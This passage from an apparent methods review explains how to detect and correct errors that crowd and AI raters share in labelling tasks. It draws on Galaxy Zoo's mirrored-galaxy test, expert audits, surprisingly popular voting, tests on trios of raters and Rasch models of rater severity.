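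Over all 40 claims, the method made no errors and updating under assumed independence made one, a difference too small to show which is more accurate. In simulations with a high penalty for wrong labels, *JABER* accepted them in 4 to 10% of cases, compared with 11 to 17% under assumed independence. When the penalty was lower, it accepted wrong labels at least as often as updating under assumed independence did, because it weighs errors against the cost of more checks. The method was given the true strength of the bias in the simulations, but for the factual claims the researchers had to estimate it from 16 other claims with known answers, so the method still needs gold labels.

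Extra checks can be worthless. In a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between chatbot answers, further AI judgements supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong. A requester would probably have learned almost nothing from each supporting vote about whether the choice was right. The paper does not report a matching figure for human raters.

### Filters applied to real crowds

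Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters remove spammers or people with unusual opinions. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered met their needs, since most projects discard spammers' answers. In one, 123 people, 19 of whom earlier checks had identified as spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of crowd work.

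The researchers ranked raters by their average kappa with the others, by a CrowdTruth score like the one Dumitrache and colleagues use, and by MACE. MACE is a model that estimates how often a rater knows the answer instead of guessing. For the three accurate raters in the example, its estimate would be about 60% if guesses are split evenly between the labels. In the first dataset, removing the lowest 2 to 4% of raters by kappa or MACE identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody. In the second, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine raters.

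All three filters were good at detecting simulated spammers who clicked at random. They mostly missed those who always gave the most common answer, though MACE detected them in one of the two datasets. If the majority calls 95% of posts harmless, someone who clicks "harmless" every time without reading agrees with the majority on 95% of posts and passes the 90% cut-off that the three accurate raters fail.

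The results show that filters remove dissenters, but because both datasets contain opinions, they don't show that the dissenters were right. They do support setting filters cautiously, so that they remove only a few raters. In a crowd of 100 split 70 to 30 like the ten raters, removing five people would leave at least 25 dissenters, enough to keep the misleading items in dispute.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed raters for being inconsistent with themselves, not for disagreeing with others. They used PluriHarms, in which 100 people in the United States scored requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100. They found that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

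The researchers sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they compared the variance of scores within a theme with the variance in random sets of that rater's scores, and treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. Raters with below-median ratios gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per request and counted a request as harmful if the majority scored it above 50.

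The paper's appendix gives smaller numbers than the headline figure. Compared with drawing votes from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that PluriHarms contains 150 requests, so these are 11.3% and 7.3% of the total. The headline figure seems to be the sum of these percentages. If so, removing the less consistent half changed about one verdict in nine.

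Even by the lower figure, a filter that does not compare raters with the majority can change many labels. The study had no gold labels, so it cannot show whether the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such filtering would improve a model trained on the scores.

Their measure may also favor less careful raters. A rater who scores every request about self-harm at 90 and every request about money at 10 has a low ratio. A more careful rater, who distinguishes a worried parent's question about self-harm from a dangerous request, has a higher one. If many raters judge by topic alone, the filter will keep them. The researchers' evidence from another dataset, PRISM, is harder to dispute because some people rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One of them scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

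### Majorities that outvote the people affected

The dissenters may be the people who know most about an item. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a group are usually well placed to say whether a text demeans that group, but that majority vote often hides their opinion. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) adds that crowd platforms have few raters with the relevant experience. If a group makes up a tenth of the crowd, a random panel of five has no member of the group 59% of the time, and members form a majority on fewer than 1% of panels. If they all recognise a slur that nobody else does, majority vote will almost always miss it. An agreement filter may then remove these raters because their correct labels differ from the majority's.

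Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a system to find texts that the majority rates differently from members of the group the text targets. One model predicts how offensive a particular person would find a text, given the person's demographics and survey answers about online life. Another predicts which group the text targets. Together, they estimated the average rating from members of the targeted group with a typical error of 0.59 points on a five-level scale, compared with 0.76 for a model that had no information about the raters. A requester could send texts to a moderator when this estimate differs from the majority's rating. The second model is a weak point because it identified exactly the right groups for only 58 of 100 texts.

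The study shows how to look for cases where the majority missed harm to the targeted group, but it does not report how often this happened. The majority label can be an error only if the requester asked what would offend the group, rather than how the raters themselves reacted.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. They argue that projects can reach high agreement scores only by removing raters or labels that diverge, but clearer instructions can also raise agreement, as detailed guidelines did in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They also criticise statistical methods that treat raters as noisy sensors. That criticism is convincing for matters of opinion but less so for questions of fact.

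Munir and colleagues report that the threat of not being paid leads workers to suppress their own judgement and guess what the requester wants. If the three accurate raters learn that they will lose work for falling below 90% agreement, they may start to follow the cue, which would raise agreement to 1.00 without anyone being removed. This is more worrying for a requester than removing dissenters, because the requester can still go back to removed raters' answers but has no record of what self-censoring raters would have answered.

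### Test questions on the misleading items

Agreement is a much better guide when the bad raters are simply careless. Suppose seven raters are each independently right 80% of the time, and three others choose between two labels at random. The majority vote of all ten, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right 92.3% of the time. The three random raters agree with the majority on only about half the items, so an agreement cut-off easily removes them. The majority vote of the remaining seven is right 96.7% of the time.

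Weighting also works well under these conditions. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six judges with independent errors and found that learned weights beat majority vote whenever the judges differed in quality. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), two of twelve simulated raters were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels, and majority vote recovered 87.3%. When mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

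Test questions can catch careless raters and shared mistakes alike, because their answers need not come from the crowd. The result depends on which items the requester chooses and who answers them. Suppose that the ten raters from the first example must get at least eight of ten test questions right:

| Test questions | Score of the seven | Score of the three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain items only | 100% | 100% | Everyone stays |
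| Eight plain, two misleading, as in the full set | 80% | 100% | Everyone stays |
| Five plain, five misleading, with expert answers | 50% | 100% | The seven leave and accuracy rises to 100% |
| Five plain, five misleading, with the crowd's majority answers | 100% | 50% | The three leave and accuracy stays at 80% |

Requesters often prefer unambiguous test questions because their answers are hard to dispute. Such questions catch raters who are not reading, but they leave out the items on which attentive raters make the same mistake.

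The requester can also use the test results to weight the raters' answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) compares weights based on known answers with Dawid-Skene weights, which use the same formula. In the example, ten representative test questions are not quite enough for the three to outweigh the seven on a misleading item. If each record again gets one extra right answer and one extra wrong one, the seven have a combined weight of 7 × ln(9/3) = 7.7 and the three have 3 × ln(11/1) = 7.2. With 20 representative questions, the weights are 8.6 and 9.1, so the three win. Ten questions would be enough if five of them were misleading, because the seven would then have a weight of zero.

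*VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, combines the two approaches. It fixed the labels of a trusted subset during Dawid-Skene estimation and based the starting estimate of each rater's error rates on their mistakes in that subset. This can counteract a majority error only if the subset includes enough items that the majority gets wrong. Otherwise, the raters who share the mistake start with low estimated error rates.

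Expert test questions also need some raters who can pass them. If all ten raters followed the cue, they would all fail the test in the third row of the table. The requester would then have to explain the cue in the instructions and test the raters again, or give those items to the experts.

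## Finding shared errors when there is no answer key

Test questions with expert answers can expose a mistake that most raters share. But many projects have no experts to write them, and on some questions nobody knows the answer. Requesters can still look for shared mistakes in the labels themselves, though the labels alone may not be enough to find them.

### Votes that fit two answers

Suppose a requester wants raters to mark a post as abusive if it attacks or threatens someone, but every rater checks for swear words instead. Each rater marks 90% of posts with swear words as abusive and 10% of the others, and the raters depart from the swear-word rule independently of one another.

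| Kind of post | Posts | Raters who answer "abusive" | Right label if swearing is abuse | Right label by the requester's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with swearing | 30 | 90% | Abusive | Abusive |
| Swearing, no attack | 10 | 90% | Abusive | Harmless |
| Attack without swearing | 10 | 10% | Harmless | Abusive |
| Neither | 50 | 10% | Harmless | Harmless |

The requester sees the votes but not the right labels. If swearing counts as abuse, the raters are 90% accurate and err independently. By the requester's definition, they are 74% accurate and err together on the 20 posts in the middle rows. Both accounts predict the same votes on every post, so adding raters can't show which is right. Dawid-Skene assumes independent errors, so it would fit the first account and estimate each rater's accuracy at 90%.

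The requester therefore has to add something that the votes do not contain.

### Mirrored galaxies

A requester can change the task for some raters and see whether the labels change. For example, Sap and colleagues told some raters a tweet's dialect, and Tsipras and colleagues showed ImageNet's classes side by side. Such comparisons show that something influenced the raters, but often not which labels are right. A requester can learn more by altering an item in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, even if the answer itself is unknown.

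Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, used mirror images to look for shared errors without an answer key. Seen from Earth, the arms of a spiral galaxy wind like either an S or a Z, and the two should be about equally common if the universe has no preferred direction. In the first Galaxy Zoo project, about 85,000 volunteers sorted 893,212 galaxies using six buttons, including one for each direction. Each galaxy received about 39 votes. More than 80% of volunteers chose S for 18,471 spirals and Z for 17,100, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

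Volunteers in general clicked S more often than Z, so a few eccentric people could not have caused the excess. Either the sky contained more S galaxies than Z galaxies, or the volunteers had a bias. The researchers also gave more weight to volunteers who agreed with the majority, but this did not significantly change their results.

Mirroring an image turns an S spiral into a Z spiral. If the excess of S votes is real, mirrored images should get more Z votes, and if it comes from the volunteers, S should stay ahead. Land and colleagues uploaded two mirrored copies of each of 91,303 galaxies, along with a new black-and-white copy that was not mirrored. Volunteers' habits changed from month to month, especially when a newsletter brought many people to the site at once, so votes on the mirrored copies had to be compared with votes on unmirrored copies from the same period.

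| Images | Average share of votes for Z | Average share of votes for S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mirrored | 5.53% | 6.03% | 0.51 points |
| Mirrored | 5.65% | 5.94% | 0.30 points |

S still received more votes. If t is the real excess of S votes and b is the volunteers' bias, the first difference is b + t and the second is b − t. Solving for both gives a bias of about 0.4 points and a real excess of about 0.1, which is small enough to be sampling error.

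Land and colleagues then looked at an effectively random sample of galaxies and counted those with a clear majority for one direction. They found 923 S and 839 Z galaxies in the unmirrored images, and 905 S and 864 Z in the mirrored ones. When they required a clear and consistent verdict on both versions, 739 of each remained. The double requirement removes the bias because a galaxy of either type must pass once as an S and once as a Z. The exact tie is partly luck, since the counts have a margin of error of dozens of galaxies.

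The researchers corrected the full catalogue by lowering the required share of votes for Z galaxies from 80% to 78%, which made the two totals nearly equal. They called this correction crude because the bias may vary with a galaxy's distance or brightness. *Does the Universe Have a Handedness?* (2008) raises the same objection, noting that direction is much easier to see in large, bright galaxies.

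The test did not identify the cause, which could be a quirk of human vision or the design of the website. It could detect only errors that affected one direction more than the other. If volunteers overlooked faint arms equally often in S and Z galaxies, mirroring would not reveal the error.

Few labelling tasks allow an alteration that keeps the right answer the same but changes raters' answers if they share an error. Mirroring a photograph of a pet ferret does not change its species, but raters who mistake it for a black-footed ferret would make the same mistake with both versions. With text, the alteration may change the right answer. If a requester replaces "Christians" with "Muslims" in a post and raters find the new version more threatening, they may be biased, or they may know something about the threats each group faces in the country concerned.

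### Outside measures

Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, used a program that traces spiral arms to locate the volunteers' bias more precisely. They first tested the program on mirror images of 29,250 galaxies. The winding direction it reported reversed in all but five cases, so the program had practically no bias of its own.

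They also found that volunteers almost never disagreed about the direction of a galaxy's spiral. When some people voted S, the others usually voted for an elliptical galaxy or a disk seen from the side, not for Z. The extra S votes therefore came from people who would otherwise have said they saw no spiral arms. A requester who looked for the bias in disagreements between S and Z would have found almost none of it.

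This explains why replacing the volunteers' judgments of direction with the program's was not enough. An excess of two to three standard errors remained as long as the volunteers' votes determined which galaxies counted as spirals. Hayes and colleagues therefore trained a second program to pick out the spirals, using features that should not depend on direction, such as colour and arm length. It learned from volunteers' votes, but on equal numbers of S and Z galaxies. When they tried to predict direction from the same features, 45 versions of the model were right only 49% to 51% of the time. The excess disappeared among the spirals that the second program selected, even when the volunteers' votes determined the direction.

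A program that learns from crowd labels normally learns the crowd's mistakes too. Hayes and colleagues blocked one mistake by hiding the direction, but their program could still have learned to overlook faint arms of both kinds. An outside measure can reveal only errors that it does not share with the raters. This limit also applied to the software that Chen and Joo used to measure facial muscles, and the software's own mistakes could explain part of the apparent bias in the labels.

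*Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) disputes that the sky is symmetrical. It argues that a bias in selecting spirals would favour the same direction everywhere, so it could not produce an asymmetry that reverses between opposite hemispheres. The argument supports a real asymmetry in addition to the volunteers' bias, but it does not explain why volunteers still chose S more often when Land and colleagues mirrored the images.

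### Choosing items for an expert audit

Where no instrument can measure the right answer, a requester may still be able to pay an expert to label a few hundred items. These must include some items on which the raters were unanimous, because shared errors often occur there. Many requesters would leave those out and send the expert only the items on which raters disagreed, since errors are more frequent among them.

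Suppose raters agree unanimously on 8,000 of 10,000 items. The requester draws 200 of these at random and another 200 from the disputed items.

| Items | Total | Audited | Found wrong | Items that each audited one represents | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 8,000 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Disputed | 2,000 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 600 |

An estimated 1,000 labels, or 10%, are wrong, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Dividing the 70 errors by the 400 audited items would give 17.5%, which is too high because the audit over-represents disputed items. An audit of disputed items alone would miss an estimated 400 wrong labels that nobody had questioned.

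The same weighting lets a requester concentrate on items with a suspected cue, such as quoted insults. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, 2020) used this approach to choose social media comments for labelling. They sorted comments into five groups by how likely each was to mention an identity group and how hateful a program predicted it to be, then oversampled three of the groups. Every comment kept some chance of selection, so they could weight the results back to the original population. An audit should also give every item some chance of selection, because a requester who checks only quoted insults will miss a mistake about song lyrics.

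Finding no errors in a small audit proves little. If an expert finds no errors in n randomly chosen items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 unanimous items and no errors, the rate could still be 3%, or 240 wrong labels among the 8,000.

The expert should not see the crowd's answer before labelling an item. ImageNet's creators apparently missed many wrong labels because they were checking existing ones. Experts may also share a mistake with the crowd or with one another, so it helps if at least some have a different background.

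### Asking raters to predict other people's answers

A requester without experts can ask raters for their own answer and for the share of other raters they expect to give each answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a larger share of votes than raters predicted on average. This can reveal cases in which the majority is wrong, because people who know that a common belief is false often also know that it is common.

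The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, historic city there, and they expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted. On average, people therefore overestimate the share of "yes" votes, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

Weighting votes by confidence does not solve the problem, because people who are wrong can be as confident as people who are right. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is not) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The people in the model reason perfectly. They know what share of people would vote yes if each statement were true and what share would if it were false, but they don't know whether it is true. For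 Philadelphia, 95% would vote yes if it were the capital and 67% if it were not. For Columbia, 67% would vote yes if it were the capital and 17% if it were not.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

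Votes and confidence are the same for both questions, so no method that uses only these can get both right. The questions differ in how people predict others will vote. Someone who votes "yes" on Philadelphia considers it 67% likely to be the capital and so expects a "yes" share of 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% = 86%. A "no" voter expects 71%. Since two thirds of people vote "yes", the average prediction is 81%, well above the actual "yes" share of 67%.

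The rule works if the right answer gets more votes than it would if it were wrong, even if it does not get a majority. People who consider both possibilities predict a vote share between the two, so the right answer gets a larger share than the average prediction.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. In the art study, people assumed that most works are cheap, so the majority rarely recognised an expensive one. A typical professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote among professionals did so only 10% of the time. Under the rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive.

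The rule made 48% fewer errors than majority vote on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge questions, in the one study that used raters from Mechanical Turk. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of those questions, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When predictions are close to 50%, the rule usually selects the majority answer. Raters may have expected a close vote on these questions, or some may have answered "about half" to avoid thinking about the prediction.

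The rule cannot correct a mistake that nobody recognises. Suppose 95% of raters accept a photograph of an ordinary fox cub as a kit fox, and on average predict that 90% will. "Kit fox" is then more popular than predicted, so the rule selects the wrong answer. The rule also needs dissenters to realise that they are in the minority. If 70% of raters follow a misleading cue and everyone expects 70% of the others to agree with them, the average prediction for the wrong answer is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. This is below the actual 70%, so the rule selects the wrong answer again. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

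Predictions take more effort when there are many possible answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the surprisingly popular rule to rankings. The original rule would need a prediction for every possible order, but in the extended version people predict only the others' top choice or a single ranking. Raters could also give false predictions to help their preferred answer win, but a requester can discourage this by paying for accurate predictions.

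Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, also ask raters about other people's answers, but use the predictions as the labels. In two experiments, 1,590 Democrats and Republicans judged whether statements were arguments and then said how they thought others would judge them. In both, the parties differed less in their beliefs about others than in their own judgements. The method does not require a minimum number of raters, so it suits projects that collect only a few labels per item.

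The labels can still be wrong when the gap is smaller, because members of both parties can be wrong about other people in the same way. Even a rater who predicts other people's answers perfectly will report the wrong label for an item if most people make the same mistake about it.

### Comparing trios of raters

Other methods try to detect dependence from the labels by fitting a model. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, propose a test for programs that choose between two labels, and the same mathematics applies to human raters. Three raters can answer "yes" or "no" in eight combinations. If their errors are independent, the share of items on which all three say yes is

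π·a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − π)(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃),

where π is the share of items whose true label is yes, and aᵢ and bᵢ are rater i's accuracy on items whose true labels are yes and no. The other seven combinations have similar formulas. Since the eight shares must add up to 1, they provide seven separate equations, which is just enough to solve for the seven unknowns.

The equations have two solutions, because swapping the labels does not change the votes. Raters who are 90% accurate on "yes" items and 80% accurate on "no" items would produce the same votes as raters who are 20% accurate on "yes" items and 10% accurate on "no" items if the true labels were reversed. Requesters normally choose the solution in which raters do better than chance.

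Four raters can form four trios, and each rater belongs to three of them. The test solves the equations for each trio and compares the three estimates of each rater's accuracy. If the errors are independent, the estimates should match. If some raters share mistakes that others do not, the estimates will usually differ, because some trios include more of those raters than others do.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried this with four programs on each of three public datasets. On the first, the programs' errors were almost uncorrelated, and the estimates differed by only about one percentage point. On the second, a collection of emails, the average error correlation by the paper's measure was 0.006 for one label and 0.067 for the other. The estimates were good for the first label but inconsistent for the second. On the third dataset, the estimates were about equally noisy for both labels.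 The researchers present these runs as illustrations and had tried hard to make the programs independent, so the results do not show how often the test would succeed elsewhere.

Raters who judge posts by whether they contain swearing would pass this test. Their answers are independent once one knows whether a post contains swearing, so every trio of raters gives the same estimates, in which 40% of the posts are abusive and each rater is 90% accurate on both labels. By the requester's definition, the raters are only 70% accurate on abusive posts and 77% on harmless ones. Their errors on abusive posts have a correlation of 0.12 by the paper's measure, well above the 0.067 that produced inconsistent estimates for the emails.

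Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that consistent estimates from all four trios imply uncorrelated errors, but they have no proof for two-label tasks. The swearing example contradicts the conjecture as they state it. Comparing the trios can reveal dependence that is uneven across raters, but it can't distinguish a cue that affects everyone equally from the truth.

The problem is easier to see with numerical scores. When two raters score the same item, the truth cancels from the difference between their scores. The average squared difference is therefore

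D₁₂ = v₁ + v₂ − 2c₁₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the average squared errors of the two raters and c₁₂ is the average product of their errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, c₁₂ is zero, and three raters provide enough differences to calculate

v₁ = (D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃) / 2.

If every pair instead has the same value c, the formula gives v₁ − c. If v is 1 for each rater and c is 0.5, the estimate of average squared error from every trio is 0.5, half the true size, and the estimates agree perfectly. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues prove that the test for scores does not detect equal correlations between all pairs. The test also misses a constant error. If all raters are half a point too generous, that half point cancels from every difference.

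In *Max-MIG*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2019) try to overcome this problem by using the items as well as the labels. They imagine doctors from three hospitals labeling medical images. Hospital B supplies 50 of the 60 doctors, and its junior doctors repeat the mistakes of the senior doctor who advised them, so hospital B decides the majority vote. They train one model to predict the label from the image and another to predict it from the doctors' answers, rewarding the models for agreeing on the same image but not on different ones. If the hospital B doctors share a habit that has nothing to do with the image, it will not help the models agree.

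The method assumes that once the true label is known, the image gives no further information about the doctors' answers. A visible cue that misleads the doctors breaks this assumption. If all the doctors mistake a certain kind of scar for a tumour, the image model can learn to recognise the scar, and both models will then give the same wrong label. The method's guarantee also requires a group of doctors who err independently and whose answers contain all the information the whole crowd has about the true label.

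### Strict and lenient raters

Researchers who score exams have long used statistical models to separate the quality of an essay from the severity of its marker. Kennedy and colleagues applied a model of this type, the many-facet Rasch model, to 50,070 social media comments labelled by 11,143 raters. Instead of one question about hate speech, raters answered ten, on matters such as whether a comment was insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. Most of the answers were on a five-step scale. The model is

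log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j gives comment n answer k on question i, as opposed to the next less hateful answer, k − 1. The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, how hateful the comment is;
- δ_i, how hard it is to get a hateful answer on the question, which should be higher for genocide than for insults;
- α_j, how high the rater's threshold is for calling something hateful;
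- τ_k, how hard it is to move from answer k − 1 to answer k.

If one rater's α is 0.69 higher than another's, the first rater has half the odds of moving up to the more hateful answer. The model can therefore correct a comment's score when the comment happened to go to raters with high thresholds. This requires enough overlap in the comments people rate to compare the raters, so Kennedy and colleagues gave each person six comments from a common reference set along with 20 others.

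But suppose that every rater's threshold is higher by c than it should be, perhaps because the instructions made them cautious. The right side becomes

θ_n − δ_i − (α_j + c) − τ_k = (θ_n − c) − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The probabilities are the same as if the raters had the right thresholds and every comment were less hateful by c, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from the data. The usual solution is to fix the average threshold at zero, which builds the shared error into the comments' scores and leaves only differences between raters visible. Kennedy and colleagues reported a reliability of 94% for their scores, but they note that reliability can be high because raters agree on a biased assessment.

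The model can also include an analysis called differential rater functioning, which tests whether a rater's threshold depends on the group a comment is about. It subtracts one more term, β_jm, the change in rater j's threshold for comments about group m. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) cites earlier work on the same comments (Sachdeva and others, 2022), which found that raters label differently when a comment targets a group they identify with. This finding relies on comparing raters inside and outside the group. If all raters shared a higher threshold for comments about that group, the model would give those comments lower scores and show no difference between raters.

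Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to AI raters. They gave nine language models the same ten questions and fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human answers. All nine had lower thresholds than the median human rater, ranging from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater whose threshold is zero, those two models had 1.2 and 3.6 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers.

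Sachdeva and Boudol could see that all nine AI models called comments hateful more readily than people do only because the human scores provided a fixed reference. When they fitted their statistical model to the AI answers alone, the resulting scale ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but a requester with only those answers could not have detected the shared tendency.

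The fixed scale also revealed some more specific differences:

- All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims than for other comments. For comments about gay people, their thresholds were generally higher.
- Most models had lower odds of giving a more hateful answer when the questions came in reverse order, with genocide first. The effect was significant for four models, whose odds fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.
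- The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would suggest, but were more reluctant to call a comment dehumanising. One comment told an immigrant, with swearing, to learn the language. It was dehumanising according to 65% of human raters and 22% of the AI raters.

These differences do not show that the models were wrong, because the human scale contains any errors the human raters shared. For instance, people may too often fail to recognise hatred of Muslims. An expert audit could help decide whether the models or the human raters were more accurate, though the experts would first need to agree on a definition of hate speech.

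### What each method can detect

| Method | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the task | An influence of whatever the requester changed | Errors that are the same in every version; often, which version is right |
| Altered items, such as mirror images | A bias that the alteration should reverse or remove | Errors that affect both versions alike |
| Outside measure | Errors that the measure does not share | Errors in anything it does not measure, or that it learned from the crowd |
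| Expert audit | Shared errors of any kind, and roughly how common they are | Errors too rare to appear in the sample; mistakes the experts share |
| Surprisingly popular answers | A majority mistake, if enough people know better and expect to be outvoted | A mistake that nobody recognises |
| Beliefs about others' answers | Differences between groups that shrink when raters predict others' answers | Mistakes that most people make |
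| Trios of raters | Errors that some raters share more than others | A cue that affects all raters equally; a constant shift in scores |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Differences in severity between raters, including towards particular groups | A shift common to all raters, unless the scale is fixed from outside |
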